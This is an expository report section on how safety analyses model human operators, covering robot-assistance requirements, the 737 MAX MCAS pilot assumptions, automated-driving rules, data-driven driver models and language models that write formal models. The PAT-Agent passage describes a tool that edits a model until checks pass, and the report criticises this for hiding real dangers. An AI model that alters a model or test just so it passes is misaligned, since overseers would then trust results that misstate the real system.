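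An engineer can also leave the person's behaviour unconstrained and specify how the robot must respond to it. Chakraborty and colleagues did this for a robot that helps people get dressed, a task in which contact is unavoidable. Hazel Taylor and colleagues had already analysed what the person or the robot could do wrong and derived 146 requirements in ordinary English. Chakraborty's team rewrote these in FRETISH, a restricted form of English that NASA's FRET tool translates into temporal logic.

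For the hazard "user obstructs path", the original advice was to track the person, warn them at a boundary, "and/or" provide an emergency stop. Chakraborty and colleagues split this into three requirements. The first was to pause and remind the person to keep still when a collision is possible. It was identical to a requirement from another stage of dressing, so the two were merged. After splitting and merging the rest in the same way, they had 117 different requirements.

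The person appears mainly in the conditions, and the robot has the duty to act. One requirement reads:

Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped

The tool turns this into a formula that requires the robot to be stopped at the step when it loses track of the person. On its own, the formula would allow the robot to move again at the next step, even if it still cannot locate the person. Precise wording makes such gaps visible, but a person still has to notice them.

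The requirements in these examples depend on the robot detecting what the person does, and none obliges the person to keep still or speak clearly. The original text required the robot to detect possible collisions with "a high level of accuracy", which became a probability of at least 0.9. Read literally, this allows the robot to miss one in ten. "Timely" corrective action became action within 30 seconds. Both numbers came from the judgement of an expert who had run dressing experiments in the laboratory.

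FRET can also check whether any robot could satisfy all the requirements together. For example, it found that one requirement was to confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately, while another was to use several channels of communication before confirming an incomplete spoken command. These conflict when a spoken command is both ambiguous and incomplete. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed new wording but did not report whether it removed the conflict. Several other groups of requirements failed the check because they did not specify the robot's starting state, and some checks ran out of time. The work produced a clearer specification, but proving that a robot meets it is a separate task.

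### One handover, checked three ways

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) compared a formal model with real people. They studied a humanoid robot, BERT 2, handing an object to a person as the two assembled a table. The robot holds out the object and should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling gently.

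The team estimated how often the handover succeeds. Their first estimates were almost 100 per cent from probabilistic model checking, 80 per cent from simulation, and 88 per cent from trials in which ten volunteers made ten attempts each.

The formal model's results were too optimistic because it left out the possibility that the robot could drop the object and let the sensors repeat their readings until they gave the right answer. The simulation showed that the robot could drop the object but overstated the rate, at 20 per cent compared with 3 per cent when the team tested the real gripper. The trials showed that some people pulled too gently for the sensor to detect, and that the robot sometimes lost track of the object.

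Webster and colleagues then corrected both models. In the formal model, each sensor now had one chance per handover, with failure rates from the trials. They added the gripper's failure rate and that of a software fault found in the improved simulation. The new prediction is simply the probability that nothing fails:

(91/98) × (95/98) × (98/100) × (499/500) ≈ 0.880

The factors are for the pressure sensor, the location sensor, the gripper and the software. The corrected simulation gave 87.8 per cent.

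The three answers now agreed closely, but this is weak evidence for the models because the team had fitted them to the trials. A hundred trials also leave a margin of several percentage points. The earlier disagreements were more useful, since each led to a fault in the robot or in a model. The three methods also differed on other requirements:

| Problem | Model checking | Simulation | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
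| Robot drops the object | left out at first | found, but too often at first | 2 of 100 |
| Robot does not sense a gentle pull | rate taken from the trials | tuned to match the trials | 7 of 98 |
| Control software crashes | added after the simulation | 1 of 500 | none in 100 |
| Robot exceeds its starting speed limit | no speeds in the model | 63 of 500 | 20 of 98 |
| Robot moves too fast within 10 cm of the person | no speeds in the model | never came that close | none in 90 |
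| Robot lets go when the person is not ready | ruled out | none in 53 | situation never arose |

If the software crashes once in 500 handovers, 100 trials have an 82 per cent chance of missing it. The simulation may have caused the crash, but Webster and colleagues sensibly kept it in the analysis. The formal model did not cover the speed violations, which may matter more than a failed handover to someone standing next to the robot.

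Eight of the ten volunteers had experience with robots, and all ten practised until they had succeeded three times in a row, so they were not a cross-section of future users. Even so, four succeeded every time and one succeeded only six times out of ten. In the formal model, by contrast, the person always looks, reaches and pulls correctly.

This matters most for the last row of the table. Because every volunteer was ready every time, the trials could not show how often the sensors wrongly report that a person is ready. Webster and colleagues set that rate to zero in the formal model, so the model leaves out the sensor error that could make the robot let go too soon. To estimate the rate, they would have needed volunteers who looked away, hesitated or let go.

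## 2018 to 2026: what safety rules assume pilots and drivers will do

The rules for approving aircraft and cars also contain operator models, often just a sentence or a number. These models can determine how safe the machine itself has to be, because a manufacturer that is allowed to assume the pilot will correct a failure needs fewer safeguards against it.

### Four assumptions about a 737 pilot

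The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. It acted during manual flight with the flaps retracted, whenever a sensor showed that the wings met the air at too steep an angle. The pilot could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still showed too steep an angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

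One faulty sensor could therefore push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing considered unwanted activation when it assessed the design. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, which the US National Transportation Safety Board published in September 2019 after two fatal crashes, lists four assumptions that Boeing made about the pilots:

- They readily recognise the movement and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
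- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- They act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls, for example by re-trimming.
- They follow the memorised procedure for the failure.

Boeing used these assumptions for the flight controls of all its airplane models, and they were consistent with Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules and guidance.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the work of an international team that examined the aircraft's approval, gives the number behind "immediately". FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait before they correct a failure, often one second for recognition and three for reaction. Manufacturers seem to have treated those four seconds as a prediction about airline pilots. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so before the assumed pilot responded it would move

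0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees

which the pilot should have been able to overcome. In the accidents, the first activation lasted nine or ten seconds, long enough for about two and a half degrees.

Boeing assumed that crews would respond in time, so it rated unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determines how reliable the equipment must be. US rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic condition, so if Boeing had assumed that some crews would not respond in time, it probably could not have let one sensor trigger MCAS.

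For some less common flight conditions, the rating was "hazardous", with a required probability of at most 10⁻⁷. Boeing's analysis multiplied the probability of the failure by the probability of being in those conditions, which it took as 10⁻³. The failure itself could then have a probability of up to

10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this was not a standard use of the 10⁻³ figure, which it thought was meant for choosing flight tests.

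### What the tests left out

Boeing tested its assumptions on pilots in an engineering simulator. According to the NTSB, engineers moved the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column become heavier.

The engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the test pilots had one problem with one clear symptom. On an airline flight, a false reading from the sensor would also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by shaking the control column, and alerts that the two airspeed readings and the two altitude readings disagree. The crew would have to deal with several alarms that seemed to point to different problems.

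The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that substantiated the FAA's figures for pilot response times. The three-second reaction time dated from decades earlier, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second. Test pilots also know which failure is coming. A NASA study of working airline pilots found much longer times even for abnormal events that the pilots expected, and in FAA studies some private pilots took minutes.

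The House Transportation Committee reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic.

In another test, meant to show that a pilot could control an out-of-trim aircraft, Boeing used three seconds of movement at 0.2 degrees per second, or 0.6 degrees. MCAS could have produced 0.81 degrees of movement in the same time.

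### What three crews faced

The same type of sensor failure occurred on three flights. On each flight, the stick shaker started around take-off, and the airspeed and altitude alerts appeared.

| Flight | Left sensor above right by | Crew's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the aircraft's previous flight | about 20° | Countered several activations, then switched off electric trim, switched it on again and finally left it off | Landed |
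| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | about 20° | Countered more than 20 activations in six minutes, the last few only partly | 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | about 59° | Countered the first activation partly and the second fully, then apparently switched off electric trim | 157 people died |

The NTSB concluded that none of the three crews responded as assumed, including the crew that landed safely. That crew worked through the checklists for unreliable airspeed, altitude disagreement and a runaway stabilizer.

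The Ethiopian crew apparently did move the cutout switches that disconnect electric trim, as Boeing had relied on pilots to do. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. The flight recorder shows two short electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact, which suggests that electric trim had been reconnected. MCAS activated five seconds later and the nose dropped. A safety analysis that recorded only whether pilots used the switches would count this crew's response as a success.

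Indonesia's final accident report, published in October 2019, also listed the assumptions about pilots as a contributing factor. It noted that these assumptions had followed industry guidelines.

### Which operator models could have exposed the gap

The investigators did not test other operator models on MCAS, so the comparison in this section is this report's own analysis. Several suitable methods existed by March 2016, when Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds.

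The simplest method was a model checker with an operator who may press anything, which the Finnish nuclear industry had used since 2008. If the analyst lets the sensor show any value, the checker can find a path on which the reading stays too high and MCAS keeps activating. Suppose each activation moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees nose-down and the pilot reverses only 2. After five activations the stabilizer is 2.5 degrees further nose-down than at the start, although the pilot has responded every time. To dismiss this pilot as unrealistic, Boeing would have had to explain why no real pilot would trim back too little.

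A task model could have revealed a problem that arises even when the crew makes no mistakes. Boeing expected pilots to recognise *continuous* nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer and then use the cutout switches. But MCAS stopped when the pilot trimmed and started again five seconds later. If the task model requires continuous movement before the crew starts the procedure, a checker can find a path on which the crew counters every activation and never has a reason to start it. Bolton and colleagues had published a language and translator for such checks in 2011.

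Comparing the machine with its operator's mental model, as Rushby did, would also have revealed a mismatch. Boeing had removed the description of MCAS from the draft crew manual, so a mental model based on the manual would not have included it.

Cognitive architectures were the only models that could have helped much in evaluating the four-second figure, because they can simulate a pilot dividing attention among several alarms. Their predictions of absolute times were too uncertain to replace the figure, but they might have shown that it was doubtful.

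All these methods depend on the analyst starting with the faulty sensor. An analyst who copied the simulator test and modelled only a moving stabilizer would have left out the same alarms that the test did.

### What regulators changed

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure before they assume pilots will respond correctly, and that the FAA develop tools for validating such assumptions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted manufacturers to provide validated recognition and reaction times for each failure. It also wanted test pilots to wait that long before recovering.

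Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. According to an interim FAA policy notice, the Act requires manufacturers of large airliners to disclose safety-critical information and the FAA to assess new systems at several milestones during certification. The Act also set a deadline after which new approvals would require an alerting system that helps pilots decide what to do first. In December 2022 Congress exempted the two 737 MAX versions still awaiting approval from this requirement.

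The technical rules took longer. An advisory group had proposed changes to the rule on safety assessments in 2001, and the joint review called the guidance still in use in 2019 "geriatric". FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardised the criteria for assessing aircraft systems, including flight controls. The accompanying guidance, FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, has separate sections on justifying assumptions and on what the flight crew does.

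The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) has worked on the evidence for those assumptions. GAMA (2023) made recommendations on crew assumptions, response times and how to choose representative pilots. The association followed it in December 2025 with *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (GAMA, 2025). The choice of pilots matters because a company test pilot who knows the system well may respond much faster than an airline pilot who has never heard of it.

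### One pilot in the cockpit

If one of two airline pilots leaves the cockpit, the other has to notice and correct every problem alone. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies the cruise while the other sleeps. A later step would be single-pilot operations, with one pilot for the whole flight.

Supporters argue that automation already handles most tasks during cruise and that new systems could handle more. They also have a precedent, because one pilot is already alone at the controls when the other visits the toilet or takes a short nap. The proposal would give pilots more chances to rest and let airlines assign fewer pilots to long flights.

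The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether having one pilot in the cockpit for part of a flight would be as safe as having two. In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in two scenarios. In both, the first officer, or another pilot in that role, flew alone until the captain returned. In one scenario, a passenger became ill, recovered and then had a heart attack. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed, the second just as the captain returned.

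The lone pilots rated their mental workload on a scale from 0 to 10. The median was 3.0 in the medical scenario and 7.9 in the hydraulic one, where individual ratings spanned the whole scale. No crew flew the same emergency with both pilots present from the start, so the ratings do not show how much the colleague's absence added to the workload.

In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain to return and recover. The crew later changed the choice in four of those eight runs. One pilot headed for Lisbon without noticing that strong crosswinds had closed the airport, and the two pilots discovered the mistake only when they reviewed the decision together.

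The procedure also required a returning captain, who might be groggy after sleep, to observe for 15 minutes without acting or joining in decisions, and it assumed that captains would comply. In 11 of the 18 runs, the captain started working before the 15 minutes were up. These captains had been waiting in a briefing room or coffee bar and knew they were not groggy, so they had less reason to wait than someone who had just woken up. But several pilots said that a fixed waiting time would not work in real operations either, and a captain who returns to an emergency has a strong reason to help.

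Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, combined this study with others and concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate equivalent safety. They gave several reasons:

- A colleague notices that a pilot has become incapacitated after about 90 seconds on average, according to one simulator study, and available sensors are less reliable, especially for partial incapacitation.
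- Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking.
- Nobody cross-checks the lone pilot's actions, and no system can yet do this for every task.
- The lone pilot has to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, while healthy pilots need the toilet about every two hours.

The study does not show that the proposal is unsafe. The researchers could not judge how well some planned systems would work because manufacturers had not given them the details. But the manufacturers are asking for the change, so it is reasonable to expect them to supply the evidence. The pilots' federation IFALPA goes further, arguing that automation can help two pilots but cannot make up for the loss of one.

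EASA accepted that today's cockpits are not good enough for the reduced-crew proposal. It now plans to develop "smart cockpit" technology, such as systems that monitor pilots' alertness, and to gain experience with it on flights that still have two pilots. Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* reports that the agency's original target was 2027.

Single-pilot flying is already common in smaller aircraft, but regulators have had trouble with its conditions there too. In September 2026 the FAA withdrew exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain older Cessna Citation business jets. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the agency cited safety concerns and widespread noncompliance with the exemptions' rules. A month later, the head of the FAA supported looking for another way to allow such flights, according to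 *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026).

### Two drivers in one car regulation

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways without the driver having to watch the road. When it took effect in 2021, it allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes.

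The regulation uses human drivers in two ways. First, the person in the car serves as a safeguard and must take over when the system signals. Boeing gave its pilots the same role, which is dangerous if the person's abilities are overestimated. Second, the regulation uses an imaginary "competent and careful" driver to define which collisions the system must be able to avoid. If it underestimates what such a driver can do, a system could pass even though it crashes in situations where a good driver would not.

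The yardstick driver is a short calculation. When another car cuts in, the driver behaves as follows:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Notices a risk when the other car has moved sideways from its lane centre by | 0.375 m |
| Evaluates the risk for | 0.4 s |
| Starts to brake after a further | 0.75 s |
| Reaches full braking after a further | 0.6 s |
| Full braking | 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s² |

Suppose the other car is slower by v metres per second and keeps its speed. If braking increases steadily to its full value a, the gap that the driver needs when first noticing the risk is

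1.15v + (0.6v − 0.06a) + (v − 0.3a)² / 2a

The three parts are how much the gap shrinks before braking, while braking builds up, and under full braking. If a car is travelling at 60 km/h and another cuts in at 40 km/h, the speed difference v is 5.6 m/s. The parts are about 6.4, 2.9 and 0.7 metres, or 10 metres in total. The system therefore has to avoid a collision if the gap is 12 metres. With a gap of 8 metres, the model driver would crash too, so the regulation counts the collision as unpreventable.

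This driver is better than real ones in some respects, because it never looks at a phone or gets tired. But it responds only after the other car has moved sideways, and only by braking. A careful person might see a slow lorry ahead of the other car, expect that car to pull out, and slow down earlier. The amended regulation therefore also includes a second model, which can start braking gently before a situation becomes critical.

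### Ten seconds to take over

When the system needs the driver, it issues a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the car starts slowing to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. After a severe failure, it may start slowing at once. The system must also check that the driver is available, for example by monitoring eye closure and head movements.

Most drivers in experiments respond within ten seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found a mean takeover time of 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Many of these experiments put drivers in urgent situations. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports that 26 drivers who could take over at their own pace in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

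Drivers also need time to drive well after they take back control. *Transition to manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. At 130 km/h, a car travels 360 metres in ten seconds and 1.4 kilometres in 40. Ten seconds is therefore probably enough for most people, but not everyone, to take the wheel, and many would still drive badly at first.

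The regulation at least accounts for a driver who never responds, because the car then stops by itself. This is much safer than the 737 MAX design, which also relied on an uncertain model of the operator, but in which MCAS kept moving the stabilizer until the crew stopped it. However, a car stopped in a motorway lane can be hit from behind.

Newer rules still use a human driver as the standard but rely less on a single formula. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it doesn't specify those drivers' reaction times or braking rates. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation covering automated driving systems in general. The draft would require a manufacturer to present a structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe. Authorities would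 combine an audit of that argument with tests and with reports from vehicles in use.

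## 2014 to 2026: operator models learned from data, and people who supervise AI

The model driver in UN Regulation 157 always reacts to a risk after the same delay. Real drivers vary, and an analyst can find out how much by fitting a model to recordings of them. This replaces some of the analyst's assumptions with evidence, but the evidence covers only the people and situations in the recordings.

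### Drivers measured in a simulator

In 2014 Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues built a separate model for each driver they studied (*Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior*). The drivers steered through four courses in a car simulator while a phone app prompted them to answer calls or texts. The team recorded the steering angle every 30 milliseconds and tracked the drivers' wrists, elbows and shoulders with a Kinect camera.

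A program sorted the recordings into 50 types of road situation, based on the next four seconds of road, the obstacles and the car's position in its lane. It then split each type into three according to the driver's posture over the previous two seconds, which gave 150 groups. The model finds the group that matches the present moment and predicts what the driver will do from how that driver steered over the next 1.2 seconds in that group's recordings. If 10 of 100 recorded paths drifted off the road, the model predicts a 10 per cent chance that the driver will drift off now.

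The team joined such groups into a longer road with a right turn and a left turn. The result is a Markov chain, which PRISM can check. One of the queries was

Pmax=? [ distracted U unsafe ]

which asks for the highest probability that a distracted driver ends up off the road.

### What uncertain data do to a guarantee

PRISM needs to find a highest probability because 10 in 100 is only an estimate. Sadigh and colleagues let each probability in the chain take any value in a set around the measured one, and the checker then finds the worst case. In the simplest version, a measured probability p can be anywhere from

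c · p to (2 − c) · p

where c is a confidence level that the analyst chooses. With p = 0.1 and c = 0.6, the range is 0.06 to 0.14. Suppose a road has four bends like this in a row. The measured value gives a 34 per cent chance of leaving the road somewhere, but the range gives anything from 22 to 45 per cent.

The confidence level c expresses how far the analyst trusts the measurements, so the interval narrows as c rises, whereas a statistician's confidence interval widens as its confidence level rises. The formula also ignores the number of recordings. Drifting off in 2 of 20 recordings and in 200 of 2,000 both give p = 0.1, but an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 32 per cent for the small sample and from about 9 to 11 per cent for the large one. Over four bends, the small sample is compatible with any risk from 5 to 78 per cent. A guarantee based on 20 recordings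 would therefore be of very little use, however thorough the model checking.

Sadigh and colleagues thought that ignoring uncertainty made the results too optimistic and that simple intervals made them too cautious. They preferred the set of all combinations of probabilities that would make the observed frequencies reasonably likely.

The computed risk was higher for distracted drivers and when there was an obstacle in the lane. The three drivers with reported results also differed. One often ended up in the left lane, and another hardly ever braked. These are comparisons between drivers and conditions, not with later drives by the same people. The model also treated each driver as either attentive or distracted for the whole manoeuvre, although a real driver may look at a phone on a straight stretch and put it down before a bend.

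### Simulated drivers who crash too often

Researchers have since fitted much more flexible models to driving data. In *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering*, Bhattacharyya, Jung and colleagues (2021) point out that drivers simulated with such models still behaved unrealistically, for example by colliding. Models with hand-written rules avoid this but do not represent the data well enough, so the team kept the rules and estimated their parameters from recorded driving. Jung, Senanayake and Kochenderfer also combine rules with learned parts, in what they call a gray-box model.

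Both weaknesses matter when an engineer uses simulated drivers to test an automated car. The engineer will waste time on accidents that real traffic would not cause if the simulated drivers crash for no reason. If they follow tidy rules, the test may leave out unusual manoeuvres that would expose a fault in the car.

### A language model trained on psychology experiments

A model of a driver cannot predict what a nurse will do. Newell hoped that one theory could cover all such tasks, and a group led by Marcel Binz pursued the same aim with a model learned from data. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) presented a large language model that predicts what people do in any experiment that can be described in words. The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

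The team further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written in ordinary language. Psych-101 contains more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the researchers processed all these data by hand.

Centaur predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. The team reports that it also predicted people well on tasks with new cover stories, tasks with a changed structure and tasks in areas outside its training data. In four economic games, it predicted human players' responses with 64 per cent accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35 per cent, which suggests that it had learned something specific to people.

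Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues at the University of Bristol found much less human behaviour in Centaur. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that the model could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. The researchers could also prompt it to respond in one millisecond, while even the fastest person in the Model Human Processor takes about 100 milliseconds. A simulated pilot with Centaur's memory would not forget a taxi clearance, so it would not make the wrong turns that NASA's modellers were trying to reproduce.

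Predicting the next choice is also easier than simulating a whole session. When Centaur predicts a participant's fiftieth choice, it can use the 49 real choices before it. A simulated nurse has only their own simulated actions to build on, so a small early departure from human behaviour can lead to actions no real nurse would take. Musslick (2025) concluded that Centaur is a significant step in prediction but not yet a reliable simulator of participants. Musslick added that a simulator does not have to explain anything. The program AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold.

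### Whether a good fit is an explanation

Bowers mainly objects that Centaur explains nothing about the mind. Two clocks can show the same time even if one has gears and the other a chip. *Centaur: A model without a theory* praises the collection of experiments as a resource but makes the same objection to the model. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching people's behaviour shows that a model shares the mechanisms of human thought.

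Binz replies that researchers can use Centaur to try out experiments before running them on people, and to develop theories. The *Nature* paper gives an example from an earlier study, in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The team gave the data to another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert when there is a tie. On a measure of misfit, where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

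The team then looked at the choices Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A new rule that weighed both considerations scored 71.7. It fitted as well as Centaur, and anyone could read it.

This is a good answer to the criticism that Centaur is useless for theory, though the explanation came from the new rule, not from Centaur. It also suggests that a safety analyst could use a learned model to find behaviour that a hand-written operator model leaves out, then add a rule for it and check the result formally. But the data would have to come from operators. Psych-101 consists largely of experiments on learning and decision-making, mostly with participants from Western countries, and it omits anything that words cannot describe, such as the feel of a control column.

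General language models without such training have also played operators, as in TEAM-SimHRA's control-room crews, but those crews needed secret corrections.

### Language models that write formal models

A language model can also write the model that a checker searches. It has to turn a description in English into correct code, but it does not have to behave like a person. Having to write that code has kept many engineers away from formal verification.

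*PAT-Agent* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two language models. One reads the description and lists the variables, the possible actions and the conditions for each action. The other turns this plan into code for the model checker PAT. The user also supplies properties and states whether each should hold. If a result differs from the expected one, the program uses the counterexample to change the PAT model and tries again, up to five times.

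They tested it on 40 systems with 133 properties in total.

| Method | Systems that met every requirement |
|---|---|
| One language model, asked directly | 38 to 53% |
| PAT-Agent before any repair | 75% |
| After one round of repair | 78% |
| After two rounds | 88% |
| After up to five rounds | 100% |

A quarter of the models needed correction, and the program corrected them all itself. The median time for a finished system was a little over four minutes.

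One of the systems was a car with a driver, a key, a door and an engine. One requirement was that the car never drive with nobody inside. The checker found a path on which the owner gets in, starts the engine and gets out, and the car then drives off. PAT-Agent then tightened the condition for driving so that the car can start driving only with the owner in it.

That is a sensible repair if the car does not exist yet and the model is its design. If the car exists, the counterexample may have revealed a real danger, and the repair only removes it from the model. The risk is greater with an operator model. Suppose the checker finds that a nurse can start a pump without reviewing the prescription. A program that edits the model until the property holds could add the condition that the nurse always reviews the prescription first. The model would then pass the check, even though real nurses could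 still skip the review.

The systems also have only about three properties each on average, and many different models can satisfy the same three. The planning model fills the gaps with common-sense assumptions, such as that a car needs fuel to drive. Common-sense assumptions about nurses tend to describe what they should do rather than what they do.

### What reviewers of this work found

In *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reviewed 34 papers on language models that write formal or partly formal models. They judged the results strong in 16 papers and weak in five. The language models were generally good at syntax, which determines whether a checker can read the code, but worse at getting the meaning right. Some papers tested only whether the code would run. Newcomb and Ochoa warn that a generated model with correct syntax but the wrong meaning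 can give developers false confidence.

The amount of human correction varied widely. In one paper, GPT-4 translated diagrams into code for a model checker, but the code never compiled at the first attempt, so the researchers corrected it by hand. In another, GPT-4o usually reached a correct model of a blockchain contract within a few rounds. Several papers recommend that people check each part of a model as the program produces it, because a wrong variable is easier to spot in a list than in finished code.

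Language models can also help with other parts of the job. One study, which used GPT-4 to suggest properties to check, recommends that developers write their own list first and then use the language model to look for gaps. In another study, language models explained counterexamples in plain language, and a considerable number of the explanations were wrong.

Most of these results are out of date, as Newcomb and Ochoa acknowledge. Most of the papers used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and the newest system in any of them was GPT-5. Current models would probably make far fewer mistakes in translating a description. They still could not be used to determine how often a hospital's nurses depart from a written procedure from its text alone, because the text does not contain that information.

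### Machines without a list of modes

Wang and Pinto found that most operator models concern automation, which they define as systems that help with a limited set of tasks in a limited set of environments. Engineers can program each case, so an autopilot has a definite list of modes. Wang and Pinto call a machine autonomous when there are too many goals and environments for engineers to program each case, so the machine has to perceive its surroundings and decide what to do.

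The methods for finding mode confusion, such as Rushby's and Degani and Heymann's, depend on that list. A drone that recognises obstacles with a neural network has no comparable list. Whether it stops for a cable may depend on the light and the background, and may change after a software update. Its operator can learn roughly how often it is right and in which conditions, but not a rule that always predicts what it will do.

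The operator's beliefs about the machine and the machine's built-in assumptions about the operator then become important. Suppose a drone is flying towards a cable that it has not detected. The operator sees the cable on the video but does nothing, believing that the drone has detected it. The drone's software treats the operator's silence as approval of the route. A model of only what the operator knows about the surroundings would not reveal the problem, because the operator knows about the cable and could have stopped the drone. The analyst also has to model what the operator believes the drone has detected and the software's built-in assumptions about what the operator has seen.

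Epistemic logic can express such nested beliefs, but few operator models use it. In Wang and Pinto's summary of formal models, only three of twelve entries represent knowledge or belief, and none of those three includes time or probability. The drone example needs belief, time and probability, because the operator has only a few seconds and the camera misses only some cables. Wang and Pinto recommend developing languages that combine all three, although this would make the checks even harder.

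They also mention that an analyst cannot simply add the workloads of separate tasks, which is a problem when one person supervises several machines. An analyst who knows the workload of watching one drone and of answering the radio usually has to collect new ratings for doing both at once.

### Checking the orders instead of the operator

Some researchers check what passes between the operator and the machine. Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, let an operator give orders in ordinary English. A language model translates each order into signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and measured quantities to temporal logic. For example,

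F[0,60] (position = stop 1)

means that the vehicle reaches stop 1 within 60 time steps. A filter then calculates whether the vehicle can physically do what the formula requires. If it cannot, the filter identifies the impossible part, and the language model explains the problem to the operator.

In one test, a school bus had to visit three stops between 8.30 and 9.00. An obstacle and a school zone that was closed until 9.00 cut off the third stop, so the mission was impossible. ChatGPT-4o classified it as feasible, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 gave no definite answer. The filter rejected all three models' translations.

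The translations also contain mistakes that a feasibility check cannot catch. The order told the bus to return to its starting point after the mission. ChatGPT-4o and Claude both wrote F[0,60] (start), which requires only that the bus is at the start at some time, and this is already true when it sets off. If the third stop had been reachable, the filter could have approved a formula that let the bus finish its round without returning. Llama 4 required the stops in a fixed sequence, which the order did not.

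The filter divides a formula into parts to speed up the check, which can cause errors. It turns an order to stay out of an area until the drone has reached its first goal into an order never to enter the area, so it may reject a mission that is possible. It may also accept an impossible mission, such as one that gives a vehicle moving at one metre per second 30 seconds to reach two places, 20 metres to the east and 20 metres to the west. The vehicle can reach either place in time, but not both. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that checking the parts separately can miss such conflicts. The route planner should then fail to find a route, but the operator would not get the filter's explanation.

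In this system, the operator only gives orders and reads explanations. Choi and colleagues do not model whether the operator would notice a wrong translation.

### People who check an AI's work

When an AI system does the work, its operator mainly has to notice mistakes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) cites studies in which people relied more on AI advice when tasks were harder and less predictable, even where the AI was less accurate. It also cites studies that found people check less carefully when they are busy or the material is complex. People may therefore check least where mistakes are most likely.

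PAT-Agent's user study gives an idea of how much tools can help. Twenty people with a computer science background modelled four systems. Half used PAT-Agent, which showed them its interpretation in tables and ran the checker for them. The others could use any other resource, including language models, but had to check and repair the code themselves. Models made with PAT-Agent gave the right result for 97 per cent of the reference properties, compared with 66 per cent for the other group's models. Most participants in both groups were new to PAT, so specialists might have needed less help.

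Huang and colleagues put such a reviewer into a mathematical model. A worker can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system, and then chooses how much effort to spend on checking the result. If the worker delegates with probability d, the task succeeds with probability

(1 − d) · w + d · a + d · (1 − a) · φ · w

Here w is the worker's own success rate, a is the AI's, and φ is the chance that the worker notices an AI error. This chance rises with the worker's effort and skill at checking. The last term covers errors that the worker notices and corrects by redoing the task. The worker chooses the balance of success and effort that suits them best. The employer loses more from a failure than the worker does and cares less about the worker's effort.

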